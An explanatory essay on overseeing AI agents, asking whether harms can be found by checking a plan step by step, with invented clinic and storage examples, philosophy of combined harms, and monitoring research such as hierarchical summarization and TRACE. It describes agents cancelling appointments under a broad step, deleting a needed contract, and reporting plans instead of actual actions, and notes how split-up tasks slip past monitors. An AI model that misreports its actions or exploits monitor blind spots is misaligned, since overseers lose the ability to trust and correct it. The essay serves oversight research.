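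People with similar brains also develop different concepts for different work. Another commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists knew that this island was part of the navigators' plan but mistook it for an emergency refuge, even though it was sometimes imaginary.

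A reply under the same essay argues that natural concepts remain unambiguous even if some people divide them more finely. Two people may have different numbers of words for snow, for example, but will still have the same idea of snow itself. That seems plausible for snow, but much less so for "preparing a system", because what that includes depends on what the system is for and who uses it.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses the related difficulty of making a goal defined in one representation of the world apply in another. Suppose programmers want a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine's model of the world treats atoms as basic units. If it can represent only worlds where atoms are basic, its goal won't apply properly to the real world, where atoms have parts. A person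 would simply redefine a carbon atom as one with six protons, but according to Arbital, there is no known general formula for doing this.

The problem can arise without new discoveries in physics, because a realistic machine would represent an aeroplane as wings for some purposes and as atoms for others, and it might find a more efficient representation at any time. Dividing something valuable into parts can also raise a moral question. If people value minds, and minds turn out to have parts, people have to decide how much to value a chimpanzee, which has some parts of a human mind but not others.

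The same could happen with a rule that the agent must never cancel an appointment. If the agent represents an appointment as a time, a patient and a confirmation, it may not count an entry with only a time and a patient as an appointment. The rule would then not protect patients who haven't confirmed.

In Arbital's diamond example, programmers write a goal directly into a machine with unlimited computing power. Today's models take instructions in ordinary language and were trained on many uses of the word "appointment", so they are unlikely to fail so completely. Borderline cases such as the unconfirmed appointments are a more realistic concern.

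### Mistaking a different division for different values

An observer who overlooks a difference in concepts may draw the wrong conclusion about someone's values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this using mazes with 3 × 3 blocks. Some squares in the blocks, called notches, are passable. A person who treats a block as a single obstacle walks around it, while one who notices its parts can take a shortcut through the notches.

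The researchers compared two programs that infer which of two goals, pink or yellow, a person prefers. The standard program assumes that the person understands the maze correctly. The other also considers how the person might see it, using

P(R, T | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) P(R, T),

where R is what the person values, T is how the person thinks the maze works, and ζ is the route taken.

Suppose someone goes to the pink goal in one maze and the yellow goal in two others, where pink can be reached only through notches. Assume that people choose their preferred goal, among those they think they can reach, 95% of the time. The table gives the probability of these three choices for four kinds of person.

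| Preferred goal | Notices the notches? | Probability of the three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Yellow | yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Pink | no | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Yellow | no | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

If all four are equally likely beforehand, an observer who considers only the people who notice the notches will be 95% sure that this person prefers yellow, while one who considers all four will be about 90% sure that the person prefers pink.

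The two programs' answers differed in the same way in the researchers' simulations, and the standard program gave a wrong answer with high confidence. When 100 people watched the routes, 70% correctly inferred the preference in this difficult case, compared with 98 or 99% in the three easier ones. The instructions had told them that some people overlook notches, so observers without that warning might do worse.

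An overseer could make the same mistake about a model. The clinic's manager might conclude that the agent doesn't care about patients, when it had only classed the cancellations as routine preparation. Training the agent to value patients more might not change what it lists in its next plan.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. The maze results support a weaker conclusion, because the successful program only had to allow for the possibility that the person saw the maze differently. It inferred the person's view and preference together, without sharing that view or settling it first.

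### Measuring and reducing the difference

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) showed that training can bring a model's concepts closer to people's. The researchers used a task in which people see three images and choose the odd one out. They first adjusted one model, the teacher, to match a small existing set of human choices. The teacher then judged many more images, and the researchers trained other vision models to match its judgements.

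They tested the results on new choices by 473 people at three levels. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority of people, and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Guessing would give 33% agreement.

| Images to compare | Models before training | Models after training | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
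| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models improved most on broadly different categories. For example, one model placed lizards near plants with similar textures or colours before training, and near other animals afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, did about as well as the better vision models had done before this training.

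These levels form a hierarchy of kinds, not parts. A model could learn that a lizard is more like a fish than a fern without learning how people divide a lizard into parts, let alone a plan into steps. But researchers could adapt the method by showing people and a model three small steps and asking which two belong to the same larger step. If people usually grouped "make a backup" with "pause new bookings" and kept "cancel unconfirmed appointments" separate, while the model grouped all three, the test would reveal the mismatch before the model planned anything.

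A researcher can also look for a model's own categories without specifying them in advance. *Asking without Telling* (2020), which also studied kinds rather than parts, used a probe to sort language models' internal representations into groups and compared those groups with human categories. BERT, an early language model, had a distinct group for dates. The method can miss categories that a model has, so failing to find a group for cancellations wouldn't show that the model lacked the concept.

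### Is translation enough?

A model doesn't need to share its overseers' division into parts if they can translate its division into a familiar one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing words for them to share. To demonstrate this, they taught a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers. Length is easy to measure, so this is only a small step towards a shared word for a model's way of grouping actions.

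When two divisions cut across each other, translating between them requires smaller pieces. In the pixel grid, the halves, the rim and the square can all be built from four regions, the eight central pixels and the ten rim pixels in each half. In the clinic, the smaller pieces are individual actions, such as cancelling one patient's appointment. A program could sort these under headings the manager has chosen, including "changes to patients' bookings". She would then see the cancellations whatever the agent called the step, but she would have to think of the right headings beforehand.

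Translation also has to start from what the agent will do or has done, not just from its account of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared plans, actions and final reports in 2,327 sessions. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of its actions, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The measure is coarse because it compares only the order of six broad types of action. Even so, a final report that repeats the plan's wording is a poor way to find out what a step included.

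Another objection is that overseers don't all divide things into the same parts. People often disagree about whether several things form a whole, and in Muttenthaler and colleagues' hardest comparisons one person matched the majority only 62% of the time. The clinic's computer technician might agree with the agent that clearing out unconfirmed entries is part of preparing the system, while the receptionist would disagree, so no model could match them both.

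This objection is strong against requiring a shared division but weaker against the narrower requirement. The technician loses little by reading one extra line, so the plan can list separately anything either of them would want to judge. With many overseers, such a plan might become too long to read carefully. The clinic could limit its length by agreeing in advance on a few kinds of action that always count as separate steps, such as any change to a patient's booking.

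People often manage without such rules because they know what their colleagues care about. An experienced technician who thought of the cancellations as preparation would probably still mention them to the manager. An agent could do the same if it could predict which actions the manager would want to know about, even if it still divided the work differently.

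## Can a harm be found by checking a plan part by part?

The clinic's manager missed the cancellations because the agent's plan included them in a larger step instead of listing them separately. Other harms aren't part of any single step, so an overseer could miss them even after agreeing with the agent on every part of the plan.

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. The main disk holds a contract that the company must keep for another five years, and the backups of that disk go back ten years. A cheaper archive holds duplicates that nobody needs. The agent proposes three steps, and the manager would have listed the same three:

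1. Move files that nobody has opened for three years from the main disk to the archive.
2. Keep backups of the main disk for 30 days instead of ten years.
3. Empty the archive.

The agent takes the second step two months after the first, and the third a day later. The table shows where copies of the contract remain.

| Stage | Main disk | Archive | Backups | Copies in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | yes | no | yes | 2 |
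| After step 1 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| After step 2 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| After step 3 | no | no | no | 0 |

Each step is routine and harmless on its own. Any two of them would still leave a copy somewhere. Even all three would do no damage if the agent emptied the archive before moving the files.

A manager who judges each step separately will approve them all. Checking pairs wouldn't help here, and checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since a plan with 20 steps has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. The manager would do better to ask what each step does given the rest of the plan. Leaving out any one of the three steps would save the contract, so asking this about any of them can expose the harm.

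### Organic unities

Moral philosophers have a more general reason not to judge a whole by adding up verdicts on its parts. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Philosophers call such wholes organic unities. Moore suggested in the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, that things neither good nor bad in themselves may form a whole that is very good or very bad.

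*Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) discusses someone who enjoys another person's suffering. Suppose the suffering has a value of −10 and the pleasure +4. The sum is −6, so the pleasure would improve the situation. Yet the whole seems at least as bad as the suffering alone. Moore believed that the value of a pleasure in itself can't depend on its surroundings, so he had to count the pleasure as good even here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*, he therefore placed the badness in the combination, which would have to subtract 4 to cancel the pleasure.

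Critics explain the example without organic unities. Kant held that happiness is good only in someone with a good will, which would reduce the value of the spectator's pleasure to zero or less. Dancy (2003) argues in *Are there organic unities?* that even a part's intrinsic value can change with its context. Heathwood describes another reply, that "being pleased" is too incomplete to have any value, and only a fuller state, such as "being pleased by someone's suffering", can be good or bad. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* also denies that such pleasure is an organic unity.

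Checking parts in isolation is unsafe even if, as these replies maintain, values add up. If a pleasure is bad because of its object, a reviewer who sees only the pleasure will misjudge it. Whether or not values add up, the reviewer needs to know what surrounds the part.

Moore distinguished the parts of a valuable whole from the means that bring something about. The three storage steps are means, and they are bad because of what they cause together, so the lost contract isn't strictly an organic unity. Harms that several steps cause together are the subject of a different debate.

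### Harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's best-known example of a combined effect is the harmless torturers, which Julian Sanchez describes in a 2014 blog post. In one version, each of 1,000 torturers turns a switch that puts a different victim in agony. In another, each torturer raises the current for all 1,000 victims by too little for any of them to notice. The victims end up in the same agony, and Parfit held that the second group acts just as wrongly as the first. His *Theories That Are Directly Self-Defeating* (1984) states the general possibility: "though each harms no one, we together harm other people".

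One reply is that each torturer does cause harm. All the turns together put 1,000 victims in agony, so each turn adds, on average, a thousandth of each victim's agony. Across all the victims, this equals the whole agony of one victim, the same as in the first version. The victims may not notice a single turn, but the first and last settings feel very different, so the pain must change somewhere in between.

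Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, distinguishes cases like this from triggering cases, in which most acts change nothing and one act causes a large harm. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time customers have bought 25. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is 1/25 × 25, or one more chicken raised and killed. Kagan accepts that this calculation doesn't work when no single act could make a difference that matters.

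The storage plan is closer to a triggering case. Kagan points out that if exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the order by not buying. Similarly, the company loses the contract only because all three steps happen.

Calculating the expected loss can help an overseer who sees only one step. Suppose that emptying an archive saves $200 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the last copy of a record worth $500,000. The expected loss is $500, which is more than the saving, so the step isn't worth taking without a check, even though it would usually do no harm.

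In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew his earlier explanation of such cases, which appealed to the effects of what people do together. He argued instead that each person should choose the act with the best expected results, treating what others do as part of the circumstances. For a plan, this means judging each step given the other steps.

That test can fail when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. If an automatic clean-up would also have emptied the archive that night, cancelling only step 3 or only the clean-up wouldn't have saved the contract. Neither seems to matter when everything else is held fixed. But the manager, unlike one torturer among a thousand, can reject or change the whole plan, so she doesn't have to decide which step is to blame.

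To find a harm that builds up gradually, an overseer has to keep a running total of whatever the steps change, such as the number of copies or the days of backups. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that an act can contribute to an outcome even if it doesn't make the difference by itself. In her main example, which comes from Parfit, ten thousand people each add a pint of water to a cart for ten thousand thirsty men, so each pint gives each man only one more drop. Similarly, a rule that approved any cut of up to 1% in the backup period would approve 100 successive 1% cuts, which would leave 37% of the original period.

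### Oversight by division

Dividing a task is still attractive because people can't judge some tasks as a whole. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which lets it help with harder questions in the next round.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) tested this method on simple algorithmic tasks. Models trained this way learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. But these tasks can be divided in known ways without losing anything, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would find a harm spread across a plan.

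Factored cognition is the related idea that people could solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces, with each person working on one piece and seeing little of the rest. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) calls it an open question how many natural tasks can be divided this way, citing work by Ought, a research organisation that studied the idea.

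Their own test used novels. A program cut each book into about 200 sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of summaries, usually through three more levels, until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing summaries and picking the better one from a pair, without having to read the whole book.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the models' summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and some human summaries scored no higher. On average, though, the model did much worse than people. Its summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than its work on any of the subtasks, so good scores on the subtasks didn't guarantee a good summary of the book.

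Some errors began at the lowest level because the model lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

Other information disappeared because it mattered only in combination. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds through small details, each too minor to include in its chapter's summary. A review of the storage plan could fail in the same way. "Emptied an unused archive" is a reasonable summary of step 3, and nothing in that step gives the reviewer a reason to ask where one particular contract went.

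Errors also passed upwards. Raters compared each higher-level summary with the summaries below it instead of with the book, so they treated mistakes in those summaries as true. If each of four levels had a 90% chance of keeping an important detail, the detail would reach the final summary only about 66% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest letting reviewers consult the original text when the summaries are confusing or contradictory, although this wouldn't help with a summary that was clear but wrong.

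GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so this task no longer has to be split into so many parts. But records of agents' work can be much longer, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, observes that nobody can approve every action of an agent that runs unattended.

### Monitoring with summaries of summaries

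Anthropic adapted recursive summarisation to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain that a single request to click a button could be part of a software test or a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A filter that judges each interaction separately can't easily distinguish the two.

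Their system first reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens. A model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. The report cites examples so human reviewers can return to the original interactions. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't described that harm.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. The reports on overall patterns were harder to measure. Reviewers checked suspicious reports against the cited interactions and a random sample of other interactions, and found the reports highly reliable. But they checked only reports that had raised suspicion, so this procedure provides little evidence about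 harmful patterns that the reports missed.

The 98% also applies to each interaction by itself. A summary of step 3 of the storage plan could be complete in this sense and still leave out the fact that would matter when combined with steps 1 and 2.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested the same approach on agents carrying out malicious tasks. Summarising in two stages helped monitors detect more of the tasks, and helped Claude 4 Sonnet more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is evidence that the method works outside Anthropic's own system, but it isn't specific evidence that the method catches harms that no single step reveals.

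People can deliberately spread a harmful task over requests that each look harmless. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this and other cases in which an agent's steps look safe separately but are dangerous together. It compares its monitor with MAGE, which updates a fixed-size memory as the agent works. Such a memory may lose an early clue before a later step shows that it matters. In the storage example, a note that the agent had moved some old files might be gone by the time the agent emptied the archive two months later.

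TRACE instead compresses the whole record at once, then judges the original record with the compressed version as a guide. On a test of long conversations, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55% as the conversations grew longer, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. TRACE was also the most accurate method on three other collections, but on the one with shorter records it beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than three percentage points. Keeping the original record seems most useful when the pieces of evidence are far apart, but it requires a model that can read the entire record.

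Another approach is to add layers of reviewers. *The Horizon Gap* describes a medical system modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists, in which the lower layers caught as many as 24% of individual agents' errors. More layers can catch more mistakes, but reviewers who each see only one step will not find a harm that depends on three steps.

### Checks on a model's breakdown

An overseer can run several checks on how a model has divided a plan. The evidence for most of these checks comes from related tasks, so it shows their weaknesses better than it predicts how many harms they would catch.

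The manager could ask for the plan twice, once in a few large steps and once in many small ones. Each small step should fit inside a large one. A finer version of "empty the archive" might include "delete the files moved in step 1", which would make the problem much easier to see. However, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that task lists and prose plans by the same agent matched poorly, so a mismatch is a reason to ask about the plan, not a sign of harm. The studies of how GPT-3 and GPT-4 divide stories didn't test whether small events fit inside large ones.

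Reversing the part-of question tests whether the model tracks what contains what. The model should answer yes when asked whether emptying the archive is part of cutting storage costs, and no when asked the reverse. Researchers have run this test on language models using words and definitions, not steps in a plan, and the models often fail it. The test also wouldn't reveal the lost contract, since a model could answer every such question correctly and still destroy the contract.

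Asking what is missing is more relevant here, because the plan lacks a step that checks for another copy before deletion, and reviewing the listed steps would not assess a missing one. But a general question such as "Is anything missing?" may not be enough. In the CounterCount tests, vision-language models overlooked missing parts of objects more often than added ones. If models have the same weakness with plans, the manager would do better to ask a specific question, such as "Which files will have no copy after step 3?"

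She could also ask two models to divide the job independently, then compare their breakdowns. Wu and colleagues found that changing only where the program cut a book produced quite different summaries. A second division can therefore reveal things that the first obscured, although some differences will be accidental. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, since models with similar training may overlook the same things.

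The most useful second breakdown might divide the job in a different way, such as by file instead of by action. The part for the contract would then include all three steps that together cause the harm: the agent moves the contract, its backups expire, and the agent deletes it. Nobody could read a separate account of every file, but a program could produce the accounts and list only the files that end up with no copy.

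Judging the end state avoids the choice of steps. The manager could have a program apply the plan to a copy of the system, or simulate it, and compare the files before and after. Any such check has to come before step 3, because afterwards nothing is left to restore. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tests whether ordinary requests can lead computer-using agents to do damage, and it grades harm partly by whether someone could reverse it. However, its evaluator sees only a summary of the whole run, so a detail missing from the summary can't affect the grade.

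The end state doesn't show every harm. An agent might expose private files for an hour and then hide them again, leaving the system as it was. The overseer also needs a record of what happened along the way. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes organising such records by what the agent did, what it affected and how its actions are related, with links to the original evidence. Such a record could connect the deletion in step 3 to the files moved two months earlier.
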